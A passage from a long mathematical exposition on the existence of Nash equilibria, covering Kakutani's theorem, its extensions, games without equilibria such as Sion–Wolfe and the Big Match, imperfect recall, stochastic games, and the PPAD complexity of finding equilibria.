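Kakutani applied the theorem to a general version of the two crossing graphs. Let $K$ and $L$ be compact convex sets, and let $U$ and $V$ be closed sets of pairs $(x, y)$ with $x$ in $K$ and $y$ in $L$. Suppose that for each $x$ in $K$, the set of $y$ with $(x,y) \in U$ is non-empty and convex, and that for each $y$ in $L$, the set of $x$ with $(x,y) \in V$ is also non-empty and convex. Then $U$ and $V$ have a point in common. In the uneven game, $K$ is the set of possible values of $p$, $L$ is the set of possible values of $q$, $U$ is Column's best-reply graph, and $V$ is Row's.

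The proof assigns to $(x,y)$ the set of all $(x',y')$ with $(x',y)\in V$ and $(x,y')\in U$. A fixed point of this map lies in both $U$ and $V$. If $U$ and $V$ are best-reply graphs, the map is $B$. Von Neumann had proved the same result in 1937 using integrals, and Kakutani thought the new proof was simpler.

To derive the minimax theorem, Kakutani took a single function $f(x,y)$, which one player wants to make large and the other small. $V$ contains the pairs in which $x$ maximises $f$ against $y$, and $U$ contains those in which $y$ minimises $f$ against $x$. The result about $U$ and $V$ does not require them to come from the same function. If $U$ contains the pairs in which $y$ maximises a separate payoff for the second player, the common point is a Nash equilibrium. This step seems short in hindsight, but Kakutani's paper applies his theorem only to von Neumann's results, and Nash published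 the general theorem nine years later.

### Nash's note of 1950

Nash's note is about a page long, and most of its argument consists of checking Kakutani's conditions for the map $B$. The domain is the set of strategy profiles, which is non-empty, compact and convex, so the remaining conditions are those on the images and graph of $B$.

**Best replies exist.** Nash did not spell out this step in 1950. Each player has finitely many actions, so at least one gives the highest expected payoff. No mixed strategy gives more than that action, so it is a best reply and $B(x)$ is non-empty.

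**Mixtures of best replies are best replies.** Suppose that $y_i$ and $z_i$ are both best replies to $x_{-i}$, and that each pays $m$. If player $i$ uses $y_i$ with probability $\lambda$ and $z_i$ otherwise, then

$$u_i(\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)z_i,\;x_{-i})=\lambda m+(1-\lambda)m=m,$$

so the mixture is a best reply too. The best replies of each player therefore form a convex set. Since $B(x)$ contains every combination of the players' best replies, it is also convex.

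If a player has three actions and two of them tie for best, the best replies form one side of the triangle of mixed strategies. In the uneven game, $B(p,q)$ is a corner of the square if neither player is indifferent, a side if one is, and the whole square if both are.

The set of best replies to any fixed profile is convex, but the set of equilibria need not be. Nash's game with a penalty of 10 for failing to match, for example, has only three equilibria, so most of the profiles between them are not equilibria.

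**The graph is closed.** Take a sequence of profiles $x^k$ that converges to $x$, and for each of them a profile of best replies $y^k$, such that $y^k$ converges to $y$. For every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $z_i$,

$$u_i(y_i^k,x_{-i}^k)\;\ge\;u_i(z_i,x_{-i}^k).$$

Expected payoffs are continuous, so both sides converge, and a "greater than or equal to" survives in the limit:

$$u_i(y_i,x_{-i})\;\ge\;u_i(z_i,x_{-i}).$$

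No alternative $z_i$ is better than $y_i$ against $x_{-i}$. The same holds for every player, so $y$ belongs to $B(x)$.

New best replies can appear in the limit, since an action that was strictly worse at every point of the sequence may tie for best there. This is why Row's set of best replies grows to the whole segment at $q = 1/4$. But a limit of best replies is always a best reply, which is all the continuity that Kakutani's theorem requires.

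By that theorem, some profile $x$ belongs to $B(x)$, and a profile of mutual best replies is an equilibrium.

In a footnote Nash thanked David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem "to simplify the proof", so Nash seems to have already had a longer one. Gale took a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton under Albert Tucker, according to *ReGale*, Sobel's (2009) survey of Gale's work. Oddly, several of Gale's early papers prove existence theorems without fixed points. In 1951, for instance, Gale, Tucker and Harold Kuhn derived the minimax theorem from the duality theorem of linear programming.

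### Comparing the two proofs

Nash preferred the 1951 proof, which uses more elementary tools. It needs Brouwer's theorem, a formula and some algebra. The 1950 proof needs Kakutani's theorem, which depends on Brouwer's theorem and a further limiting argument. The 1951 proof is also shorter if we count everything from Sperner's lemma onwards.

On the other hand, the 1951 proof requires inventing the map $T$ and showing that it has no fixed points besides the equilibria. Some similar maps, such as the one that multiplies probabilities by payoffs, also have other fixed points. The fixed points of $B$ are equilibria by definition, so the proof from best replies doesn't require inventing a map.

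The proof from best replies also extends more easily to games with infinitely many actions, because the definition of a best reply is the same however many actions there are. To apply $T$, we add up a player's gains over a finite list of actions. If the player may choose any number between 0 and 1, we would have to replace the sum with an integral and decide how much weight each action gets in it.

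The strategies also don't have to be probability distributions. Park quotes a version of Nash's theorem that Ky Fan published in 1966. Each player chooses a point from a compact convex set, and the payoffs are continuous. Each player's payoff is also *quasi-concave* in their own choice, which means that for any fixed choices by the others, the player's choices that yield at least a given payoff form a convex set. The best replies are the choices that yield at least the maximum payoff, so they also form a convex set, and an equilibrium exists without randomising.

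For example, let two firms choose outputs $x$ and $y$ between 0 and $1/2$, and let the price be $1 - x - y$. The first firm's profit is $x(1-x-y)$, which rises to a single peak at $x = (1-y)/2$ and then falls, so it is quasi-concave in $x$. The second firm's profit is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. The equilibrium is $x = y = 1/3$, and it is in pure strategies.

The economist Gérard Debreu extended the method in 1952, proving an existence theorem for cases in which the choices open to one player depend on what the others choose. In 1956, as Sobel recounts, Debreu and Hukukane Nikaidô each used Kakutani's theorem to prove the main lemma behind the existence of market-clearing prices. Gale had proved that lemma in 1955 using instead the result of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz that also links Sperner's lemma to Brouwer's theorem.

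### Infinitely many actions

If a player can choose any number between 0 and 1, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the whole interval. No finite list of coordinates can describe all such distributions, so the set of strategy profiles is infinite-dimensional and Kakutani's original theorem does not apply. Glicksberg, in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952), and Ky Fan, in *Fixed-point and Minimax Theorems in Locally Convex Topological Linear Spaces* (1952), extended the theorem to such sets. The existence proof for reflective oracles, which answer infinitely many questions about programs, also uses this extension.

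The statement hardly changes. $C$ is still non-empty, compact and convex, and $\Phi$ still has a closed graph and non-empty convex images. But $C$ may now lie in any *locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space*. This is a space in which we can add and scale points, and in which:

- adding and scaling are continuous;
- any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, so that limits are unique (the "Hausdorff" condition);
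- every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex one (the "locally convex" condition).

In infinite dimensions, a set that is bounded and contains its boundary need not be compact. In general, a set $C$ is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers $C$, finitely many of them also cover it. Compactness therefore depends on how closeness is defined, since that determines which sets are open.

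For instance, we could measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of numbers. The strategies "play $1/2$ for certain", "play $1/3$ for certain", "play $1/4$ for certain" and so on are then all at distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence converges, and the set of mixed strategies isn't compact. Glicksberg used a looser notion of convergence, the *weak-star topology*, in which distributions converge if the average of every continuous function under them converges. The strategies "play $1/n$ for certain" then converge to "play 0 for certain", because $f(1/n)$ tends to $f(0)$ for every continuous $f$. In this topology, the mixed strategies over a compact set of actions form a compact set.

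The closed-graph condition also needs care, because in some infinite-dimensional spaces a set can have boundary points that no sequence in the set converges to. Glicksberg therefore stated the condition with *nets*, which are like sequences but can be indexed by sets other than 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sequences are enough if the actions form an interval.

Glicksberg's proof again approximates the map and takes a limit, using a method of Bohnenblust and Karlin. Fix a small, closed, convex neighbourhood $V$ of zero, and call two points $V$-close if their difference lies in $V$. Since $C$ is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of $C$ is $V$-close to one of them. Let $C_V$ be the set of all weighted averages of these points, which is finite-dimensional. For each $x$ in $C_V$, let $\Phi_V(x)$ be the set of points of $C_V$ that are $V$-close to some point of $\Phi(x)$. This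 set is non-empty by the choice of the finitely many points, and convex because $V$ and $\Phi(x)$ are. The map $\Phi_V$ also has a closed graph, so by Kakutani's theorem it has a fixed point, which is $V$-close to some point of its own image under $\Phi$. As $V$ shrinks to zero, these approximate fixed points have a limit point because $C$ is compact, and this limit point is a fixed point of $\Phi$ because $\Phi$ has a closed graph.

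Glicksberg then deduced that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's set of actions is compact and the payoffs are continuous. The proof follows Nash's note except in showing that best replies exist. Since a player may have infinitely many actions, it uses the fact that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum.

As an example, let Row choose a number $x$ and Column a number $y$, both between 0 and 1. Row pays Column the square of the distance between them, so Row wants the numbers close together and Column wants them far apart. There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, because Row would match Column's number and Column would then move away. In equilibrium, Row plays $1/2$ for certain, and Column plays 0 or 1 with probability $1/2$ each. Column cannot do better, because 0 and 1 are the numbers farthest from $1/2$. Row cannot do better either, because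 Row's average payment is $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(1-x)^2$, which is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals $1/4$.

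## What each condition does, and games without an equilibrium

A finite game meets all the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, and so has an equilibrium, if its players maximise expected payoff and can use any mixed strategy. A game without an equilibrium must therefore have infinitely many actions, players who don't maximise expected payoff, or players who can't use every mixed strategy. Many games that violate one of the theorem's conditions still have an equilibrium.

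### No largest number

Two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number gets 1, the other gets 0, and a tie gives each player $1/2$. For any distribution the opponent uses, the probability that the opponent's number exceeds $N$ falls to zero as $N$ grows, so each player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore need an expected payoff of 1. Their payoffs add up to only 1, so the game has no equilibrium.

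Approximate equilibria don't exist here either. In an *epsilon-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. Both players would then need a payoff of at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is impossible if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/2$.

The missing condition is compactness, since the whole numbers are unbounded. A bounded set can also fail to be compact if it leaves out part of its boundary. If the players name numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, there is still no equilibrium, by the same argument. If they may also name 1, it is an equilibrium for both to do so. But compactness isn't necessary for an equilibrium to exist. If the lowest non-negative whole number wins, it is an equilibrium for both players to name 0, although the set of actions is still unbounded.

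### Payoffs that jump

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a zero-sum game in which the actions form a compact set but the payoffs are discontinuous. Row chooses $x$ and Column chooses $y$, both between 0 and 1, and Column pays Row

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y<x \text{ or } y>x+\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{if } y=x \text{ or } y=x+\tfrac12\\ -1 & \text{if } x<y<x+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

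Column wants to choose a number that exceeds Row's by less than $1/2$. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) recounts that Row can guarantee an average payoff of $1/3$ by choosing 0, $1/2$ or 1 with equal probability. Column can hold Row's average payoff to $3/7$ by choosing $1/4$, $1/2$ and 1 with probabilities $1/7$, $2/7$ and $4/7$. Neither player can guarantee a better result, and because these amounts differ, the game has no equilibrium.

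To see why Row cannot guarantee more than $1/3$, look at the probability that Row's number is below $1/2$.

- If it is at most $1/3$, Column chooses 1. Row then wins only with numbers below $1/2$, and so averages at most $1/3$.
- If it is more than $1/3$, Column chooses a number so close below $1/2$ that Row's is still smaller with probability above $1/3$. Row loses 1 in those cases and wins at most 1 in the others, for an average below $1/3$.

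Row, in turn, has a reply worth at least $3/7$ to every strategy of Column's.

- If Column chooses 1 with probability at most $4/7$, Row chooses 1 and wins whenever Column doesn't.
- If Column chooses 1 more often than that, and numbers below $1/2$ with probability at most $1/7$, Row chooses 0. Row then averages more than $4/7 - 1/7$.
- Otherwise Row chooses a number so close below $1/2$ that Column's is smaller with probability above $1/7$. Row wins against those numbers and against 1, which together have probability above $5/7$, and so averages more than $5/7 - 2/7$.

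In an equilibrium, Row's payoff would have to be at least $3/7$ and at most $1/3$, which is impossible, so the game has no mixed equilibrium. It also has no epsilon-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ below $1/21$, which is half the gap between these bounds.

The failure shows up in the graph of best replies, which is not closed. Against Column's mixture of $1/4$, $1/2$ and 1, every $x$ strictly between $1/4$ and $1/2$ earns Row $3/7$, the highest payoff available, but $x = 1/2$ earns only $1/7$. A sequence of best replies can therefore converge to a strategy that isn't a best reply.

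Restricting both players to a finite grid guarantees an equilibrium, but Row's equilibrium payoff depends on the grid. Aspect and Ewerhart found that it is $2/5$ if the interval is cut into an even number of equal parts (at least four) and $3/7$ if the number is odd (at least five). In the odd case, small changes to the payoffs near the line $y = x + 1/2$ can change it to $1/3$ or even $1/2$, which lies outside the original gap. On the even grids, the equilibrium strategies converge as the grid becomes finer, but their limit is not an equilibrium, because Row could get $3/5$ by choosing 0 against Column's limiting strategy.

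A game can also lack a Nash equilibrium when its payoffs are continuous in each player's choice separately. *On equilibria on the square* (1996) constructs such a game without even a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the game has no Nash equilibrium either.

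Continuity is not necessary, however. If two players each name a number between 0 and 1 inclusive and the higher number wins, the payoffs jump wherever the numbers tie, yet both players naming 1 is an equilibrium. Philip Reny gave a general condition in 1999 that covers this game. Suppose that the strategy sets are compact and convex, and that each player's payoff is bounded and quasi-concave in their own strategy. A player can *secure* a payoff at a profile if they have a strategy that yields at least that payoff when the others play their strategies in the profile or any strategies close enough to them. Reny called a game *better-reply secure* if, whenever a sequence of profiles converges to a profile $x$ that is not an equilibrium and the payoffs along the sequence also converge, some player can secure strictly more at $x$ than their own limiting payoff. Under these assumptions, every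 better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium.

In the highest-number game, at any profile other than $(1,1)$, at least one player names less than 1, so the opponent can secure a payoff of 1 by naming 1. This exceeds the opponent's limiting payoff unless that payoff is already 1. In that case the other player's limiting payoff is 0, and that player can secure $1/2$ by naming 1. The condition therefore holds. Reny's theorem also applies to mixed strategies if we treat each distribution as a single choice, and Sion and Wolfe's game must violate the condition in that form. Games with continuous payoffs always satisfy the condition, though some games that violate it also have equilibria.

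### Players who dislike randomising

The best replies in Nash's proof form convex sets because expected payoffs are averages. In *Equilibrium Without Independence* (1990), the economist Vincent Crawford studied players who don't rank gambles by expected payoff and may consider a mixture of two equally good gambles worse than either.

The uneven version of Matching Pennies can show the effect. Row's expected payoff is the probability of getting at least 1, plus twice the probability of getting 3. Suppose that Row squares both probabilities first:

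$$V = \Pr(\text{at least }1)^2 + 2\Pr(3)^2.$$

If Column plays heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $3q^2$ to Row and tails is worth $(1-q)^2$. Both are worth about 0.40 at $q = 1/(1+\sqrt3)$, about 0.37, but choosing between them by tossing a fair coin is worth only 0.32. Because $V$ is strictly convex in the probabilities, a mixture of two different gambles is always worth less than the better one, so Row never randomises. Column values gambles in the same way but can only get 1 or 0, so squaring the probability of 1 does not change which action Column prefers. In an equilibrium Row would have to play a pure strategy, Column would respond with the opposite face for certain, and Row would then switch. So this four-cell game has no equilibrium.

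Crawford's alternative, *equilibrium in beliefs*, treats the probabilities as each player's belief about the other's action. These beliefs must give positive probability only to best replies. In the example, Column believes that Row plays heads with probability $1/2$, and Row believes that Column plays heads with probability about 0.37. Given these beliefs, both actions are best replies for both players. Such an equilibrium always exists in finite games with continuous preferences, because we can replace each set of best replies by the smallest convex set that contains it and apply Kakutani's theorem. But the beliefs need not match behaviour. For example, Row may play heads every time while Column believes that the odds are even.

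Convex best-reply sets aren't necessary for an ordinary equilibrium either. If two players with these preferences both gain from matching, each way of matching is an equilibrium. In games where higher actions by the others make higher actions more attractive to each player, theorems about monotone maps show that pure equilibria exist without assuming convexity.

J. B. Rosen's *concave games*, from 1965, keep convexity but relax another assumption, that each player's options are independent of what the others choose. Each payoff is continuous, and concave in the player's own strategy. The permitted profiles can form any non-empty, compact, convex set, so they may include a shared constraint. For a profile $x$, Rosen considered the permitted profiles $y$ that maximise

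$$\sum_i u_i(y_i,x_{-i}).$$

Kakutani's theorem gives an $x$ that belongs to its own set of maximisers. If one player could gain by a permitted change, that change would also increase the sum, which $x$ already maximises, so $x$ is an equilibrium. This proof needs concave payoffs because a sum of merely quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave.

For example, suppose the two firms with profits $x(1-x-y)$ and $y(1-x-y)$ share the limit $x + y \le 1/2$. Each firm then wants to produce whatever the other leaves available, so every division of the $1/2$ between them is an equilibrium. Rosen also gave a stronger concavity condition that makes the equilibrium unique when the players' options are independent.

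### Players who forget

In a game with several moves, a player using a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before play begins. A player using a *behaviour strategy* instead randomises on reaching each decision point, with separate probabilities for each one. Specifying these probabilities takes far fewer numbers than giving a probability for every complete plan.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that players lose nothing by using behaviour strategies if they have *perfect recall*, which means that they never forget what they did or observed. For every mixed strategy, there is then a behaviour strategy that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the others do. At each decision point, it chooses each move with the probability that the random plan prescribes that move, given that the plan allows play to get that far. Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium in mixed strategies,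 and *Kuhn's theorem* converts it into one in behaviour strategies. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that, in standard games, the two kinds of strategy are equivalent exactly when players have perfect recall.

A player who forgets earlier moves may be unable to carry out the mixed strategy that Nash's theorem provides. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave an example of a finite game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. As Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) describe it in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, one player chooses $a$ or $b$, forgets which, and then chooses $c$ or $d$. A mixed strategy can play $a$ then $c$ half the time and $b$ then $d$ the other half, but a behaviour strategy can't, because its second choice can't depend on the first.

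*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example based on ordinary Matching Pennies, and the construction also works in the uneven game. Column must name a face in advance and confirm it when the game is played, but by then has forgotten the first choice. If the two choices differ, Column forfeits, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 0 whatever Row plays. If they agree, the usual payoffs apply.

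| | Column: heads, heads | Column: heads, tails | Column: tails, heads | Column: tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In it, Row tosses a fair coin, and Column follows the plan "heads, heads" with probability $1/4$ and "tails, tails" with probability $3/4$.

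In behaviour strategies, let Column choose heads with probability $r$ the first time and $s$ the second. Column's expected payoff is then

$$(1-p)\,rs + p\,(1-r)(1-s).$$

Column can get the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ by always naming the same face. Any risk of disagreement leaves Column with less, so every best reply has $r = s = 1$ or $r = s = 0$, which means Column plays one face for certain. Row's best reply is to match that face, but Column then does better with the other one, so no equilibrium exists.

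The payoffs are continuous and the strategies form a compact, convex square, so the condition that fails is again one on the best replies. Against a fair coin, $(r,s) = (1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ both earn Column $1/2$, but the point halfway between them, $(1/2,1/2)$, earns only $1/4$ because Column forfeits half the time. The set of best replies is therefore not convex. Fox and colleagues give the same reason why Kakutani's theorem does not apply to their game.

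Perfect recall is not necessary for an equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Čermák and colleagues found an exact condition for two-player games in which players forget only their own earlier moves and always know whether they have moved. Such a game has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies if and only if the same game with the players' memories restored has an equilibrium in which they behave identically at decision points that they could not tell apart in the original game. The example fails this condition because Column, if able to remember, would confirm heads after heads and tails after tails.

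A more extreme case is *absent-mindedness*, in which a player can't remember whether they have already made a decision. In an example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two identical exits. Taking the first exit earns 0, taking the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart, so a pure plan takes the first exit or neither, and no mixture of these plans earns more than 1. Leaving with probability $1/3$ at each exit earns $4/3$ on average. This behaviour strategy does better than every mixed strategy, so we can't assume that solving the game in mixed strategies gives the best that a forgetful player could do.

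Another repair treats a player at each decision point as a separate agent who takes the player's choices elsewhere as given. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, define four kinds of "multiselves" equilibrium and show that every finite game has all four. Splitting a player this way can produce equilibria in which the player does badly. For example, if we simply split Column into two agents with the same payoff, one equilibrium has Row playing heads and both Column agents naming heads. Column loses every time, but neither agent can improve the result by changing alone, because Column also loses when they disagree.

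Forgetting can be a useful assumption even for software. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the mathematics of forgetful players also describes a team with a common goal and limited communication, or several copies of one agent that don't know what the others have just learned. Designers may also want an agent to forget, to protect private data or to simplify a large game. The first programs to outplay top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker used simplifications of this kind.

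### Influence diagrams

A *multi-agent influence diagram* represents a game as a graph whose nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the player knows when making it. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed this model in a 2003 paper. If all players have perfect recall, Nash's and Kuhn's theorems together give an equilibrium in behaviour strategies (called *behavioural policies* in this literature). Even without perfect recall, Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed policies, because the diagram has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values.

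Players can often forget things harmlessly, and the graph helps to identify such cases. An arrow goes from one decision rule to another if changing the first can change which version of the second is best. A player has *sufficient recall* if the arrows among that player's own rules form no cycle. Someone who plays two unrelated games and forgets the first during the second has sufficient recall. Forgetful Column does not, because the best first choice depends on the second and vice versa. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) proved in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if every player has sufficient recall.

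If the arrows among all the players' rules form no cycle, a pure equilibrium exists, and we can find it without a fixed-point theorem. Fox and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that decides whether to offer a passenger a discount, knowing whether it has met its quota of journeys. The passenger sees the price but not the quota, and cares only about the price and the ride. We can therefore work out the passenger's best rule first, then the taxi's best reply to it.

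### Stochastic games

Much of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, uses *stochastic games*. In each period the players observe a state, choose actions and receive payoffs, and the state and actions determine the probabilities of the next state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a payoff one period later count $\gamma$ times as much. A *stationary strategy* depends only on the current state. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that a stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions, and with $\gamma$ below 1, has an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

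The proof uses Kakutani's theorem. Fix the others' stationary strategies $x_{-i}$, and let $V_i(s)$ be the highest expected discounted payoff that player $i$ can obtain starting from state $s$. Consider the stationary strategies that are optimal from every starting state. In each state $s$, they use only actions $a$ that maximise

$$u_i(s,a,x_{-i})+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,x_{-i})\,V_i(s').$$

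Any mixture of maximising actions is also optimal, so the optimal strategies form a convex set. Discounting makes $V_i$ continuous in the others' strategies, so the best-response correspondence has a closed graph.

Without discounting, the theorem can fail. In the *Big Match*, a game that Dean Gillette published in 1957, Row guesses Column's coin every day and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The first time Row guesses tails, that day's payoff repeats forever. Row wants a high long-run average payoff, and Column wants Row's average to be low. Column can hold any stationary strategy of Row's to 0. If the strategy gives tails any positive probability, Column can always play heads, and Row will eventually guess tails and get 0 from then on. If Row never guesses tails, Column can always play tails, and Row is wrong every day. But against a stationary Column who plays heads with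 probability $q$, Row can expect an average of $q$ by always guessing heads or $1-q$ by guessing tails on the first day, and one of these is at least $1/2$. Therefore no pair of stationary strategies is an equilibrium.

The cause is a jump in the payoffs. If Column always plays heads, Row averages 1 by never guessing tails, but 0 by guessing tails with any daily probability $t > 0$, however small. With discounting, and payoffs scaled so that winning every day is worth 1, Row gets

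$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-t)}{1-\gamma(1-t)},$$

which tends to 1 as $t$ tends to 0, so the jump disappears.

Fox and colleagues attribute the lack of stationary equilibria in some infinite games to absent-mindedness, since a stationary player applies the same rule in every period. They add that an equilibrium must exist if players can change their rule over time. This explanation seems incomplete, because stationary equilibria do exist under discounting, even though players still repeat the same rule. They exist because a player who sees the state knows everything relevant to the future. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson also proved in 1968 that Row has no optimal strategy in the Big Match, even with full memory, so letting players change their rule doesn't produce an exact equilibrium there.

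Fink's theorem requires players to observe the state. Many learning programs observe only part of it and keep no record of the past. A game with such programs can have no equilibrium in the strategies they can use, as in the example of forgetful Column.

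## Finding an equilibrium that is known to exist

The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani guarantee that every finite game has an equilibrium, but their proofs don't give a way to find one, because both rely on a convergent subsequence without a rule for choosing it.

A crude method always finds an equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs. We guess which actions each player uses with positive probability. By the indifference principle, the actions a player uses must all give the same expected payoff, and the unused actions can't give a higher one. These conditions are linear in the other player's probabilities, so linear programming quickly finds probabilities that meet them or shows that none do. If none do, we try another guess. In the uneven game each player uses heads, tails or both, so there are nine possible guesses, and the only one that succeeds is that both players use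 both actions. With 50 actions each, there are about $10^{30}$ guesses, so the practical question is whether a faster method exists.

### Following a path

The proof of Sperner's lemma can be turned into a search. A door is an edge whose ends have two fixed labels, say 1 and 2, and each small triangle has at most two doors. The search enters through a door on the outside boundary and leaves each triangle by its other door, if it has one. It can never return to an earlier triangle, because that triangle would need a third door. The search therefore ends either in a triangle with one door, which has all three labels, or back outside. Each search that ends outside uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one search ends in a triangle with all three labels.

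You can continue the walk without remembering earlier rooms. If label 1 is on your left as you enter, it will be on your left at every later door, so the labels of the current room show which way is forward. But the walk can be long. Cutting each side of the triangle into 1,000 parts gives a million rooms, and each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies that number by 100.

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a similar method for two-player games in 1964. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best reply. The *Lemke-Howson algorithm* exempts one action from this condition and keeps the condition for all the others. In the uneven game, exempt Row's heads:

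1. Row starts with heads for certain and Column with the best reply, tails, so $(p,q) = (1,0)$. Row's heads is not a best reply, but it is exempt.
2. Against tails, Row's best reply is tails, so Row may start using it, and $p$ falls. At $p = 1/2$, Column's heads becomes as good as tails. If $p$ fell further, Column would be using an inferior action, so $p$ stops there.
3. Column may now use heads, so $q$ rises from 0 while $p$ stays at $1/2$. At $q = 1/4$, Row's heads becomes a best reply. The exemption is no longer necessary, and $(1/2, 1/4)$ is the equilibrium.

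From each stop, the path can continue in only one way without going back. As in the house, it can't return to an earlier stop, and since there are finitely many stops, it must end at an equilibrium. (Games with ties need a rule for breaking them.) This proves Nash's theorem for two players without using Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem. The algorithm is often fast in practice, but in 2006 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel published games in which the number of stops grows exponentially with the number of actions, whichever action we exempt.

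### The class PPAD

In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems with this path structure. Its central problem, *End of Line*, concerns a graph with $2^n$ nodes, one for each string of $n$ zeros and ones. The graph is too large to write out, so the input is two small circuits that compute a proposed successor $S(u)$ and a proposed predecessor $P(u)$ for each node $u$. There is an arrow from $u$ to a different node $v$ if $S(u) = v$ and $P(v) = u$. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one out, so the graph consists of separate paths, loops and isolated nodes.

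The node $00\ldots0$ has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find another node with exactly one arrow. There must be one, because the path that starts at $00\ldots0$ has to end somewhere. However, following that path to its end may take nearly $2^n$ steps. Either end of any other path is also a correct answer.

*PPAD*, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed", is the class of search problems that we can translate into End of Line in polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem in PPAD is *PPAD-complete* if we can also translate End of Line into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class.

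Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium of a four-player game, up to an exponentially small error, is PPAD-complete. Two pairs of researchers independently extended the result to three players, as Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng recount in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). In 2006 Chen and Deng proved it for two players. This surprised many, because two-player games have exact rational equilibria that a simple path-following algorithm can find.

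The harder half of these proofs translates End of Line into a game. Tim Roughgarden's *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) says that every equilibrium "effectively performs a gate-by-gate simulation" of the circuits. Small groups of players act as the gates, and the probabilities with which they choose their actions represent numbers.

A gate that copies a number works much like Matching Pennies. Suppose player $v$ plays 1 with probability $p_v$, and two other players, $w$ and $z$, each play 0 or 1. If $w$ plays 0, $w$ gets 1 point when $v$ plays 1. If $w$ plays 1, $w$ gets 1 point when $z$ plays 1. Player $z$ gets 1 point for choosing differently from $w$. If $p_z$ were below $p_v$, then $w$ would play 0 and $z$ would respond with 1, making $p_z = 1$, a contradiction. If $p_z$ were above $p_v$, then $w$ would play 1 and $z$ would respond with 0, making $p_z = 0$, again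 a contradiction. So $p_z = p_v$ in every equilibrium. If $w$ gets only $1/2$ point for playing 0 when $v$ plays 1, the same argument gives $p_z = p_v/2$. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou combined many such gates into one large game, then compressed it into a game with four players, each of whom chooses on behalf of many players in the large game.

### Why the problem is not NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is a trivial question of this kind, because the answer is always yes.

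Finding an equilibrium is unlikely to be as hard as NP-complete problems. A standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. Suppose we could translate each formula into a two-player game and work out the answer from any equilibrium of that game. Even an unsatisfiable formula would give a game with an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be a short proof that no assignment works. Most researchers doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a short proof.

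Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but it may not have one that meets an added condition, and deciding whether it does can be hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a player's expected payoff is at least a given amount.

No one has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is also unproven. The evidence that no such algorithms exist is that decades of work on Brouwer fixed points, equilibria and related problems have not produced one.

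### Exact equilibria and FIXP

With three or more players, it may be impossible to write down an equilibrium as a list of fractions, even if all payoffs are whole numbers. Nash gave an example in 1951, a simplified poker game in which each of three players holds one card, high or low. It has a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{21 - \sqrt{321}}{10} \approx 0.308.$$

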